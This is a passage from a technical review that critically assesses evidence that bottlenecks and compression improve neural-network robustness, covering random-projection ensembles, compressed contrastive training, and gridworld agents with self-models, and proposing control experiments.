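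Later work continued to use such losses as a defence. *IB-RAR* (2023) reports better robustness than ordinary training and other bottleneck methods, with and without adversarial training. Neither comparison isolates the effect of compression, because ordinary training lacks the extra loss and the other methods also compress.

### Random projections as a defence

Carbone and colleagues start from a trained image classifier and add 3 to 15 others, each trained on its own random projection of the images. The ensemble sums the class probabilities from all the classifiers, including the original. On MNIST the projection sizes run from 8 to 20. These are apparently the side lengths of a square, so each projection would have 64 to 400 numbers in place of 784 pixels.

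The table gives percent accuracy on MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The PGD attack takes many small steps along the gradient.

| System | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 99.1 | 0.7 |
| With 6 projections of size 20 | 98.5 | 50.0 |
| With 15 projections of size 20 | 98.4 | 55.6 |
| With 6 projections of size 8 | 97.7 | 53.7 |
| With 15 projections of size 8 | 97.5 | 60.3 |

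The projections contain no learned content and the smaller ones do better, but this is weaker support for compression than it seems because Carbone and colleagues computed every attack on the original classifier alone. That classifier has one of seven votes in an ensemble with six projections and one of sixteen with fifteen. Since no attack targeted the other members, adding more of them should raise accuracy whether or not they compress.

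An ensemble of full-width classifiers, each trained from a different random start, would show how much of the gain comes from this dilution. The advantage of small projections also has an alternative explanation. A classifier that sees a heavily scrambled image probably relies on different features from the original classifier, so attacks computed on the original would work less well against it. The study reports neither the ensemble control nor a PCA or learned projection of the same size.

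An attack on the whole ensemble would also be easy to compute, since a random projection is a linear map and gradients pass straight through it. The theory for random projections suggests such an attack could do well, because the projection brings the classes closer together.

PCA defences have a related weakness, because an attacker can target the components they keep. Pfrommer and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds against any attack, but it relies on added random noise as well as projection, so it doesn't measure the effect of PCA alone.

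### Compressed training for image encoders

Lee and colleagues tested distribution shift instead of attacks, so hidden gradients can't affect their results. They added a compression term to SimCLR and to BYOL, which trains a network to predict the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. They trained the models without labels, fitted a linear readout on ImageNet photographs, and tested it on seven other sets of images. Compression improved both methods' accuracy on all seven sets. On ImageNet-C, the gain was 1.8 points for SimCLR and 2.4 for BYOL.

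As mentioned earlier, Lee and colleagues argue that the compression term should make the encoder smoother, though without a guarantee. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant *L*, the largest change in a network's output relative to the change in its input. If *x* and *x* + Δ*x* are two altered views of an image, and *e* is the distribution of encodings that the network produces, then

$$L^2 \ge \frac{1}{\|\Delta x\|^2}\,D_{KL}\big(e(z|x)\,\|\,e(z|x+\Delta x)\big).$$

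The compression term lowers the right-hand side, but that side is only a lower bound on *L*, and a guarantee would require an upper bound. The network could still respond smoothly to the training pairs and sharply everywhere else. Lee and colleagues also note that the argument applies less directly to BYOL, whose two views pass through different encoders. Yet BYOL gained more than SimCLR on ImageNet-C, so this kind of smoothness is probably not the whole explanation.

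The study has no random or PCA bottleneck among its main comparisons, but it does vary the weight on compression, β. In a shorter training run, these were the accuracies for SimCLR:

| Version | ImageNet | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.0 | 32.9 |
| Random sampling, β = 0 | 69.7 | 35.8 |
| Random sampling, β = 1 | 70.2 | 36.7 |
| Random sampling, β = 1.5 | 69.7 | 36.4 |

The version with β = 0 samples its encodings at random but has no compression term, and it gains 2.9 of the 3.8 points on ImageNet-C. The compression term adds the remaining 0.9. Random sampling limits the number of bits, so the β = 0 version still compresses somewhat, but sampling also changes training in other ways.

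The final test reads from a layer before the one that the loss compresses, without sampling. The gains therefore show that training with compression changed the earlier layers, but not how a network behaves when its information has to pass through a narrow channel.

### Correcting for clean accuracy

Compression also raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, by 0.9 points for SimCLR and 1.4 for BYOL in the full training run. More accurate networks usually do better on shifted images, so part of the gain on those images may come from higher overall accuracy rather than robustness.

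Lower clean accuracy causes the opposite problem, especially for noise thresholds. Suppose three networks lose accuracy steadily as noise increases, and the threshold is again the noise level at which accuracy falls to 75%.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Points lost per unit of noise | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 5 | 3 |
| Second | 80 | 5 | 1 |
| Third | 80 | 2.5 | 2 |

The first two are equally sensitive to noise, yet their thresholds differ threefold. The third is half as sensitive as the first but has a lower threshold. In the CIFAR-10 results of Carbone and colleagues, a 75% threshold would not exist for the ensembles because their clean accuracy was 62% to 68%. The original classifier's clean accuracy was 76.5%.

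Effective robustness is a score that corrects for such differences. A researcher first tests many ordinary networks and fits a curve *f* that predicts perturbed accuracy from clean accuracy. The fit is often done on a transformed scale, because accuracy can't go below 0 or above 100%. The effective robustness of a new network is

$$E = A_{\text{perturbed}} - f(A_{\text{clean}}),$$

the amount by which it beats an ordinary network of the same clean accuracy.

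A rough version is possible for Lee and colleagues' results, using a straight line through uncompressed SimCLR (70.7% on ImageNet) and uncompressed BYOL (74.2%) as the curve. The two models score 35.0% and 42.7% on ImageNet-C, so each point of clean accuracy corresponds to 2.2 points on corrupted images. The table shows how many percentage points of each gain remain after subtracting the amount the line predicts.

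| Test images | SimCLR, gain | SimCLR, corrected | BYOL, gain | BYOL, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted (ImageNet-C) | 1.8 | −0.2 | 2.4 | −0.7 |
| Other styles (ImageNet-R) | 1.3 | −0.3 | 1.4 | −1.0 |
| New photographs (ImageNet-v2) | 1.0 | −0.1 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Video frames (ImageNet-Vid) | 0.9 | −0.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Video frames (YouTube-BB) | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Unusual views (ObjectNet) | 2.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
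| Hard images (ImageNet-A) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

After the correction, the gains on corrupted images and other styles disappear, while those on YouTube-BB mostly remain. But two networks are far too few to fit a reliable line, and BYOL may be unusually robust for its accuracy. Training uncompressed SimCLR for longer raised its clean accuracy by 1.7 points and its ImageNet-C accuracy by 2.1, a slope of only 1.2. With that slope, both methods keep a gain of about 0.7 points on ImageNet-C. The evidence that compression improves resistance to corruption beyond its effect on clean accuracy is therefore weak, and whether the estimated effect is positive or negative depends on which ordinary networks are used for the correction.

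The correction for clean accuracy changes almost nothing under strong adversarial attacks. The accuracy of ordinary networks under these attacks falls to about zero whatever their clean accuracy, so the fitted curve is flat. An evaluation of a defence that trades clean accuracy for resistance to attack therefore needs to report clean accuracy and accuracy under attack together.

### Adding dimensions and resetting them

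Networks built with existing methods differ in many ways, so an experiment that changes only the number of dimensions should be more informative than comparing them. Bai and colleagues ran such an experiment in reverse, enlarging the input instead of compressing it. They placed the pixels of CIFAR-10 images on a larger grid and filled the gaps with a constant. An expansion factor of 5 makes each side five times as long, so 96% of the pixels are filler that is identical in every image.

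They trained a ResNet-18 on the enlarged images and let the attacker change the whole enlarged image, including the filler. In a third condition, they reset the filler to its constant value after the attack and before classification. This reset is a projection that involves no learning. The figures are accuracies in percent, and BIM is a 10-step attack similar to the 20-step PGD attack.

| Condition | Clean | PGD | BIM |
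|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 90.47 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Enlarged images | 95.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Enlarged images, filler reset | 95.63 | 88.11 | 60.02 |

Bai and colleagues conclude that the extra dimensions raise accuracy and lower robustness, and that removing the perturbation from those dimensions restores robustness. The claim that the extra dimensions lower robustness has little support, since the ordinary network's accuracy under attack was only 0.07% to begin with. The 88% isn't a restoration either, because the network on original images never came close to that accuracy under attack.

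The reset also works better because the attacker ignores it. The attacker computes the perturbation as if its changes to the filler will remain. Each step moves every pixel by the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient, so the original pixels also receive a full perturbation. But the attacker chose that perturbation to work together with the changes to the filler, and the part on the original pixels may do little on its own. An attacker who knew about the reset would attack only the original pixels. Bai and colleagues state that their attacker doesn't take the reset into account and that they aren't claiming an unbeatable defence.

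Their other results suggest that such an attack would often succeed. BIM reduced accuracy after the reset to 60% even though it took half as many steps as PGD, so the true accuracy can't be above 60%. With an expansion factor of 2, three quarters of the pixels are still filler, yet accuracy after the reset was 0.01%, so perturbing the original pixels was enough by itself to fool that network.

Clean accuracy may also have increased for a simpler reason than the added dimensions, since enlarging the images gives the later layers larger grids. The ordinary ResNet-18 in the low-rank study reached 94.6% on the same dataset without any filler.

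The experiment does support the narrow form of the geometric argument. Training leaves a network sensitive to changes in directions where the data never vary, and removing those directions blocks the part of a perturbation that lies in them. Random noise would be a cleaner test than an attack because no attacker could adapt. If the researchers added noise to every pixel and then reset the filler, the gain would measure how much the unused dimensions had reduced robustness.

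### A recurrent network with and without a bottleneck

*Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026) reports a case where a bottleneck appears to be necessary, in a test of distribution shift rather than noise or attack. The network receives a series of ten numbers from a three-variable chaotic system, rotated at random into ten dimensions, and predicts the next values. A fixed random network of 500 units processes the input, a trained linear bottleneck compresses the result, and a linear readout makes the prediction.

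The network with the bottleneck could predict new rotations of the systems in its training data and systems it had never been given, while the network without it fitted the training data but failed on both.

The effect of width doesn't fit a simple compression account. A bottleneck of three could hold the three hidden variables, but error kept falling as the bottleneck widened and was lowest at ten, the width of the input. Beyond ten, it rose only slightly. If narrowness were what lowered error, error should have risen a lot as the bottleneck became wide.

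The bottleneck is also the only part of the network that learns by backpropagation. Removing it leaves a fixed random network with a fitted readout, so the comparison changes both the width and the amount of learning. Two controls would separate these effects: a fixed random map from 500 numbers to 10, which would compress without learning, and a trained linear layer from 500 to 500, which would learn without compressing. Error rises only slightly beyond a width of ten, which suggests that the trained layer might do nearly as well as the bottleneck.

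In *Invariance before structure*, a follow-up on the same kind of network, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) added a control for learned content. They trained some bottlenecks to predict the right sequence, and others to predict the same sequence in scrambled order or a different sequence. All had the same width and training procedure. They also varied the settings of the fixed random network and measured how much the bottleneck's content depended on them. Their score is 1 if the content reveals nothing about the settings and 0 if it reveals as much as the 500 units do.

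As Rajpal and Goodman note, the score measures agreement across different networks, not the robustness of any one of them. Before training, when the bottleneck was still a random projection, the score was about 0.78. It rose to about 0.96 with the right targets and 0.85 with the wrong ones, so roughly 40% of the rise came from training a bottleneck on any target, and the rest required the targets to match the input. The level depends on the method used to estimate information, so the changes are more trustworthy than the starting value.

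The follow-up also reports that prediction error on new rotations and new systems fell throughout training with the right targets. Before training, the bottleneck is effectively a random projection, so learning improved on random compression. Comparing the error before training with that of a network without a bottleneck would show how much compression contributes by itself.

Restricting dimensions elsewhere in a recurrent network can even do harm. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to find a reward by keeping track of their speed. Low-rank connections were enough to produce the low-dimensional activity that represents location, but the networks needed high-rank connections to be accurate and to cope with new distributions of speed. The additional connections corrected errors in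 the estimated location. A network with low-dimensional activity may therefore still need high-rank connections to be robust.

### Correlations across trained networks

Another approach is to check whether, among existing networks, the more robust ones have fewer dimensions. Some results suggest they do. For example, Nanda and colleagues found extra redundancy in a ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks.

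Other comparisons point the opposite way. In the low-rank study, the ordinary ResNet-50 was 12 points more accurate than the ResNet-18 when 40% of the pixels had noise, although its last layer is wider (2,048 units versus 512). At 60%, it was about a point less accurate. The same study tested a ResNet-50 after pruning, a standard method that removed many of its weights. Pruning lowered accuracy from 31.0% to 14.5% under a 20-step attack with a limit of 8/255.

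These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a larger network can have more units and weights while its representation uses fewer directions. The sign of a correlation between robustness and "dimensionality" can therefore depend on how dimensionality is measured. Comparisons between large and small networks are also confounded by differences in depth, clean accuracy and number of weights.

Even with one agreed measure, causation could run in either direction. Having fewer dimensions might make a network robust. But training against attacks also makes a network less sensitive to changes that don't affect the label, which reduces the variance in those directions. Low dimensionality would then be a result of robustness training, and imposing it on an ordinary network might not make it more robust.

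A third possibility is that something else changes both dimensionality and robustness. Suppose a layer has 512 units and separates ten classes, whose centres have a variance of 1 in each of nine directions. If examples also vary around their centres with a variance of 0.1 in every direction, the participation ratio is about 228. If training reduces that variance to 0.01, the ratio falls to about 22. The classes also overlap less, so the network can tolerate more noise before it confuses them. Across many such networks, lower dimensionality would go with greater robustness, even though the layer's width and the distances between the centres stayed the same.

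Statistical adjustment can't fully separate the effects of clustering, clean accuracy and dimensionality, because the same training produces all three. An experiment has to set dimensionality directly. One way is to train several copies of a network with a low-rank loss at different strengths, and to train matching copies with a loss of similar size that constrains the same number of randomly chosen directions without reducing the rank. If only the low-rank copies became more robust to both random noise and strong attacks, at equal clean accuracy, low rank would be a much more credible cause.

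## One study that applied all the controls

Few experiments combine several of these controls. Phua's study of agents in a gridworld uses PCA, permutation, noise replacement, removal after training, a random projection and two trained compressors, and it also tests robustness to noise. Phua used the PCA, permutation and noise-replacement controls only to measure how well the agents judged their own accuracy. The study therefore gives some evidence that its bottleneck holds useful learned content, but not that this content makes the agents robust, and one of the removal tests suggests that it doesn't.

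### The agents and their task

The agents see a 7 × 7 patch of the grid and choose among seven actions. In the main task, an agent receives two cues, a colour and a type of object, and then moves around an empty room. It must report the colour when a signal appears and the object when a later signal appears. An episode lasts at most 32 steps. The agents learn by imitating a hand-written program that has the task's rules built in, and they act without it during testing.

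Phua took the designs from theories of consciousness and emphasises that the agents are not conscious. The simpler design, B1, has a workspace, which is a memory with four slots of 16 numbers each. The policy, the part of the agent that chooses actions, reads all 64 numbers. The cues can reach the policy only through the workspace.

B2 adds a self-model, a module that turns 89 numbers into 64. The inputs are 64 numbers from the agent's recurrent memory, 16 that summarise the workspace, 7 scores for the possible actions, and 2 measures of uncertainty. An extra output, trained with an extra loss, uses the self-model to give the agent's confidence that its report is correct. In the comparison between networks A and B, B1 corresponds to A and B2 to B, with the self-model as the learned bottleneck.

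The self-model's 64 outputs have an effective dimensionality of about two, which Phua describes as a 98% reduction from the 89 inputs. Phua does not name the estimator for effective dimensionality, and the policy or the confidence output may still use the low-variance directions.

### Confidence depends on the self-model

In the confidence experiment, the agent decides which of two faint cues it received, and on half of the trials it also outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. AUROC here is the probability that a random correct trial has higher confidence than a random incorrect one. Intact agents averaged 0.92 across 20 training seeds. When Phua set the self-model's outputs to zero, the AUROC was 0.50 for every seed, while accuracy on the cues fell only from 88.5% to 88.2%. Permuting the outputs or replacing them with noise also gave an AUROC of about 0.50.

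These collapses follow from the architecture. The confidence output reads only the self-model, so zeroing it gives every trial the same confidence, which always produces an AUROC of 0.50. Any bottleneck that is the only path to the confidence output would fail the same tests, even a random projection. Accuracy survives because the policy in this experiment reads the workspace directly.

The PCA comparison is more informative. Phua matched the baseline to the self-model's effective dimensionality, so PCA presumably had two components. The self-model predicted correctness 5.1% better than PCA. If that means 0.051 AUROC and the intact score is 0.92, PCA scored about 0.87, so two directions chosen without labels would keep almost nine tenths of the intact score's margin above chance.

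Phua concludes that the self-model selects what matters for judging correctness, not just what varies most. This is plausible, but the extra loss trained the self-model on correctness labels, so a supervised linear baseline might do as well. The paper gives no confidence interval for the self-model's advantage. The capacity match is also loose, because the confidence output receives all 64 of the self-model's numbers.

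The average does not show how the agents differed. In one agent with an AUROC near 0.5, a linear readout of the workspace predicted correctness better than the self-model did, so the bottleneck had lost usable information. For another comparison, Phua assigned 0.50 to agents that made no errors, since their AUROC is undefined. With those values included, the intact average was 0.856, with a standard deviation of 0.180.

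None of these tests measured noise tolerance. A module can predict an agent's errors well without preventing any of them.

### A twelvefold difference in noise tolerance

For the robustness test, Phua returned to the two-cue task and added Gaussian noise to the workspace slots after the agent wrote to them and before it read them. The workspace values have a variance of 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 is 4% of the signal's size. Each threshold below is the standard deviation of the noise at which accuracy on the reports drops to the 75% cut-off.

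| Agent | Noise threshold |
|---|---|
| B1 | about 0.04 |
| B1 with dropout and weight decay | 0.033 |
| B1 with workspace noise during training | 0.035 |
| B2, policy reads the self-model | above 0.50 |
| B2, policy reads the workspace | above 0.50 |

Without noise, all of B1's reports were correct. With noise of 0.10, its accuracy was close to chance, about 14% for seven actions. B2's accuracy was still above 80% at 0.50, the strongest noise tested, so its threshold is at least twelve times B1's.

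B1 fails even though its noisy workspace still carries enough information. At a standard deviation of 0.04, the signal-to-noise ratio is 625, and the Gaussian formula gives about 4.6 bits for each workspace number. If the 64 numbers were independent, they could carry almost 300 bits, while the answers to two seven-way choices take less than 6. Even at 0.50, the same calculation gives about 74 bits. Correlations between real workspace values probably reduce these totals, but the margin is large. B1's policy must be reacting too strongly to small changes in its input. A better policy reading the same 64 numbers could in principle tolerate much more noise without any bottleneck.

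The noise may also be stronger than 4%. If it stays in the slots and Phua's procedure adds more at every step, its standard deviation is five times as large after 25 steps as after one. A threshold of 0.04 would then correspond to noise of about 0.20 by a late report. This would affect the thresholds but not the comparison between B1 and B2, as long as both agents faced the same procedure.

The two reinforced versions of B1 are useful controls because standard methods might have closed the gap but didn't. Surprisingly, training with workspace noise made no difference. The paper does not report how strong that noise was, and noise well below 0.04 would have done little to prepare the policy for the levels at which B1 fails.

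B2's advantage does not extend to every kind of robustness. Phua also measured how much accuracy the agents lost on unfamiliar versions of the task. Agents with higher scores on several internal measures, including the AUROC for confidence, tended to lose more. Because the AUROC is close to 0.50 in every agent without a self-model, it mostly indicates whether an agent has one. The self-model agents may therefore have lost more accuracy under distribution shift than the others, although the correlation can't show that the self-model was the cause.

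### Removing the bottleneck after training

The last row of the table matters most for explaining the gain. In that version of B2, the policy bypasses the self-model and reads the workspace, as it does in B1. The self-model is off during the test, so it can't affect the agent's actions, yet the threshold is still above 0.50.

Removing the bottleneck after training tests whether the network still needs it when producing an output. If the gain survives, neither the narrow channel nor the content passing through it is necessary for the gain at that stage. Training must have changed the earlier layers or the readout in a way that produces the gain without the bottleneck.

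The test is fair only if the readout can use what it receives after the removal. A policy trained on the self-model's 64 numbers could make little use of the workspace's 64 numbers, even though the widths match. Phua's workspace-reading version must therefore have a policy trained on the workspace. If that policy was trained on the workspace from the start, the agent is essentially B1 with an extra branch attached during training.

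This means the self-model can't be making that version robust by filtering the noise or supplying learned content, and its extra inputs can't be letting the policy bypass the noisy workspace. The difference from B1 must come from the weights that training produced. B2 may store the cues in a form that noise disturbs less, or its policy may respond less to small changes.

Phua recognises this and cautions in the abstract against attributing the robustness "solely" to compression in the self-model. Phua is less careful in the broader conclusion, which proposes that a workspace provides the capacity to share information while a self-model provides "quality control", and describes as robust an agent that filters and monitors its own workspace. The removal result gives no evidence that filtering contributes to robustness, because the agent was just as robust, within the tested range, when the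 self-model filtered nothing.

The range tested gives only a lower bound on the noise level at which each version of B2 fails. One might fail at 0.6 and the other at 2.0, so the self-model could add protection at higher noise levels that the experiment would not have detected.

A model can also use a component it doesn't need. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, show this with a small language model whose modules communicate through a workspace. One module has facts about who holds each object, and another has facts about where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the model has to combine them. In one experiment, the researchers gave the modules a second route and switched the workspace off for half of the training examples. When they then set the workspace to zero, one model lost only 22 of 512 answers and another lost 6, so the workspace looked almost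 irrelevant.

He and Wu then replaced a message in the workspace with one from a different input. Suppose that in the original input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the other input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. If the receiving module ignores the new message, the model answers "room". If the message already contains the other input's answer and the module passes it on, the model answers "kitchen". If the module takes "Bill" from the message and looks him up in its own facts, the model answers "hospital".

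The replacement changed 76 answers to the combined answer in one model and 134 in the other, while noise of matched size changed only 3 and 2. The models were therefore using the workspace, even though they didn't need it. In a different design, where one module could read all the facts, setting the workspace to zero left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct, and replacing a message changed none. Both removal and replacement showed that the model in this design hardly used the workspace.

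So the version of B2 whose policy reads the self-model may still use it to reduce noise. The removal result shows only that another version achieves at least the tested level of robustness without it. The self-model may also just pass on a decision the agent has already made. Its inputs include seven action scores, and when the final policy reads the self-model, those scores must come from an earlier step. If they are already robust, the self-model only has to copy them.

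Removal can also exaggerate a bottleneck's importance, because the network may handle the missing values badly. In He and Wu's main models, which have no second route, a perfect guesser that had only the receiving module's facts would answer 46% to 53% of the combined questions correctly. The models answered only 21% to 27% correctly when the workspace was set to zero. Roughly 25 points of the loss therefore came from poor use of the remaining information.

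The same problem could affect Phua's tests of workspace size. B1 reported both cues correctly in 99.5% of episodes with all four slots but in only 28.1% with two, even though two slots could hold two cues. Some of that drop may come from cues overwriting each other, as Phua suggests, and some from the policy having been trained with four slots. The noise result is less vulnerable to this objection, because damage from removing a bottleneck can make an agent look more dependent on it but can't explain why an agent stays robust without it.

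### Compressors that do not compress

Phua also tested whether any bottleneck between the workspace and the policy would have made B1 robust. Phua replaced the self-model with a trained linear layer, a small trained neural network (MLP) or a fixed random projection. These agents trained only to imitate the solver, without B2's confidence loss. The test used five seeds, and Phua labels it a pilot.

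The MLP compressor reached 87.9% accuracy without noise and had a threshold of 0.023, lower than B1's. The linear and random compressors performed too poorly without noise for their thresholds to be meaningful. Taken at face value, these results suggest that a generic bottleneck does not produce B2's robustness.

But all three compressors turn 64 workspace numbers into 64 numbers, so they don't reduce the width. The self-model has the same output width but only about two effective dimensions. A trained compressor might also end up with few effective dimensions, but the paper doesn't report this. The pilot therefore doesn't test the effect of forcing information through a channel as narrow as the one the self-model seems to use.

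Compression also doesn't easily explain why the linear and random versions failed. A random 64 × 64 matrix with Gaussian entries is almost certainly invertible, so it discards nothing. A trained linear layer could learn to copy its input, which would turn the agent back into B1 and give 100% accuracy. Something else must have gone wrong, such as the optimisation or the scale of the outputs.

The policy's architecture may also explain why only the MLP version performed well. B1's policy has several layers and can compute nonlinear functions of the workspace. If the policy after each compressor was a single linear layer, only the MLP version could still compute such functions. One check would be to put a fixed rotation in front of B1's usual policy and retrain the policy. If accuracy fell well below 100%, the training procedure would be at fault.

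Lower clean accuracy can explain most of the MLP compressor's low threshold. The compressor starts 12.9 points above the 75% mark, while B1 starts 25 points above it. If accuracy falls steadily with noise, the compressor loses about 5.6 points for each 0.01 of noise and B1 loses about 6.3. By this rough calculation, the two are about equally sensitive to noise. This is unsurprising if the compressor adds a layer without narrowing anything, but it does not show how real compression would affect sensitivity.

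The pilot also complicates the main result for B2. Three of the five B2 agents stayed above 75% accuracy at a noise level of 0.50, but the other two fell below 75% at about 0.167. That threshold is much lower than the "above 0.50" of the main experiment, but it is still four times B1's and seven times the MLP compressor's, so even the weaker agents show a clear advantage.

Averaging might reconcile the two results. If three agents score 100% at a noise level of 0.50 and two score 55%, their average is 82%, so a curve of average accuracy never falls to 75%. A main threshold taken from such a curve could hide a minority of fragile agents. If instead all 20 agents in the main experiment stayed above 75% and the five pilot agents were separate, the chance that both failures would be in the pilot is only about 3%. A difference in training between the experiments would then be a more likely explanation.

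Phua ran one more pilot control, a recurrent agent with a self-model but no workspace. The cues stayed visible to this agent, and the noise went into its recurrent memory. Its threshold was 0.063. Without noise, its accuracy averaged 79.9% with a standard deviation of 16.9 points, so some agents may have started below 75%. Phua sees the result as a sign that a self-model can stabilise an agent without a workspace. However, Phua compares this agent with workspace agents, and the right baseline would have been the same recurrent agent without a self-model.

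Phua acknowledges much of this, says that the poor clean accuracy of some compressors limits what their thresholds can show, and calls for more seeds, agents with matched parameter counts, and bottlenecks in other places.

### The extra loss

Since B2 can be robust without using its self-model, the leading explanation for its robustness is how it was trained. The target for its confidence loss is 1 when the agent's intended report is correct and 0 otherwise. Unless Phua blocked the gradients, this loss also changes the layers that feed the self-model, including those that write to the workspace. That could lead the agent to store the cues more distinctly, which would help any policy that reads them.

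There is also reason to doubt this explanation. If B2 learns to make nearly every report correctly, as B1 does, almost all the targets become 1. The loss then gives the agent little new information, so most of its effect would have to come early in training. B2 also has more parameters than B1, and letting the policy read the self-model may change how the agent learns.

*Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (Xie, 2026) provides a model for the controls that would separate these possibilities. The study used agents that look for food and avoid predators in a simple one-dimensional world. Some had modules that estimated the agent's confidence, predicted its internal states and adjusted how far ahead it planned. One control kept the modules but trained them on random targets. Another replaced the modules with wider layers to match the number of parameters.

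The table gives food eaten per death in the harder version of the world, where observations were noisy and the predators' behaviour changed. The figures are averages over 20 seeds, with standard deviations.

| Agent | Food per death |
|---|---|
| No self-monitoring | 1.03 ± 0.32 |
| Modules added as extra inputs | 0.90 ± 0.20 |
| Modules built into decisions | 1.08 ± 0.35 |
| Added modules, random targets | 0.98 ± 0.30 |
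| No modules, matched parameters | 1.18 ± 0.40 |

Building the modules into the agent's decisions seemed to work better than adding them as extra inputs (*p* = 0.06). But the agents with built-in modules did not significantly outperform agents without self-monitoring, and the agents with matched parameters had the highest average. Xie therefore does not attribute the improvement to the content of the self-monitoring.

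The added modules failed because their confidence output hardly varied, and changing it had almost no effect on the agent's choices. An extra loss can train a module successfully without making the agent use it, so B2's good confidence scores are no evidence that its actions depend on the self-model.

Xie's results measure performance over all of training, not tolerance to added noise. If the groups are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference between integrated modules and no modules runs from about −0.16 to 0.26, so a sizeable benefit remains possible. B2's advantage in noise tolerance is also far larger than any difference in Xie's table. Xie's study can't establish that extra parameters or an arbitrary loss caused B2's advantage, but it shows how much the interpretation can change once those controls are available.

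### The runs that are missing

The workspace-reading version of B2 is already close to B1 with an extra loss. The most useful next experiment would eliminate the remaining difference by removing the self-model from training as well.

| Agent to train | What it would test |
|---|---|
| B1 with a confidence output that reads the workspace | Whether the extra loss is enough without a self-model |
| The same agent with shuffled correctness labels | Whether the loss needs accurate targets |
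| B1 with a two-number compressor | Whether a narrow channel is enough without the extra loss |
| The two-number compressor with the extra loss | Whether the loss and the narrow channel work together |
| B2 without the extra loss | Whether the self-model's structure and inputs are enough |

If B1 with the confidence output became as robust as B2, the self-model would be unnecessary both during training and afterwards. Shuffling the correctness labels would then show whether the agent had to learn about its own errors. The labels need shuffling only among reports from the same stage of training, or they would still reflect that later reports are more often correct. This control becomes weak once nearly all the labels are 1, because shuffling then changes few of them. Phua's harder confidence task, where accuracy was about 88%, would provide more varied labels.

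The two-number compressor should come in learned, random and PCA versions. For the random and PCA versions, the researcher would freeze B1's workspace so that it can't adapt to the projection. Two numbers are enough in principle for seven actions, because a linear readout can separate seven points around a circle. A random projection to two numbers may still have too low a clean accuracy for a useful comparison, in which case wider versions would help. Remeasuring the self-model's effective dimensionality in the noise task would also be useful, because there the self-model has to support seven actions as well as a confidence score.

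All these agents should have the same kind of policy as B1, with equal tuning. Comparisons between them should match clean accuracy as well as width.

Crossing permutation with noise takes more thought, because we would learn little here from swapping the self-model's whole vector between episodes. The policy reads either only the self-model or only the workspace, so it has no second path.

A better test would swap one group of the self-model's inputs at a time, in the version whose policy reads the self-model. For example, the workspace summary could come from another episode while the recurrent memory and the action scores stay unchanged. The replacement should come from the same step and the same noise level. If swapping the action scores destroyed accuracy while swapping the workspace summary did little, the self-model would probably be passing on an earlier decision. If swapping the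 recurrent memory reduced accuracy much more with noise than without it, B2 would be relying on a source that the noise doesn't reach directly. A swapped input could conflict with the others and mislead the self-model, so replacing each group with its best constant would be a useful check.

The noise range should extend until every type of agent fails, and each agent should have its own curve. If about 60% of B2 agents are highly robust, as in the pilot, a sample of 20 would still leave that share uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points either way.
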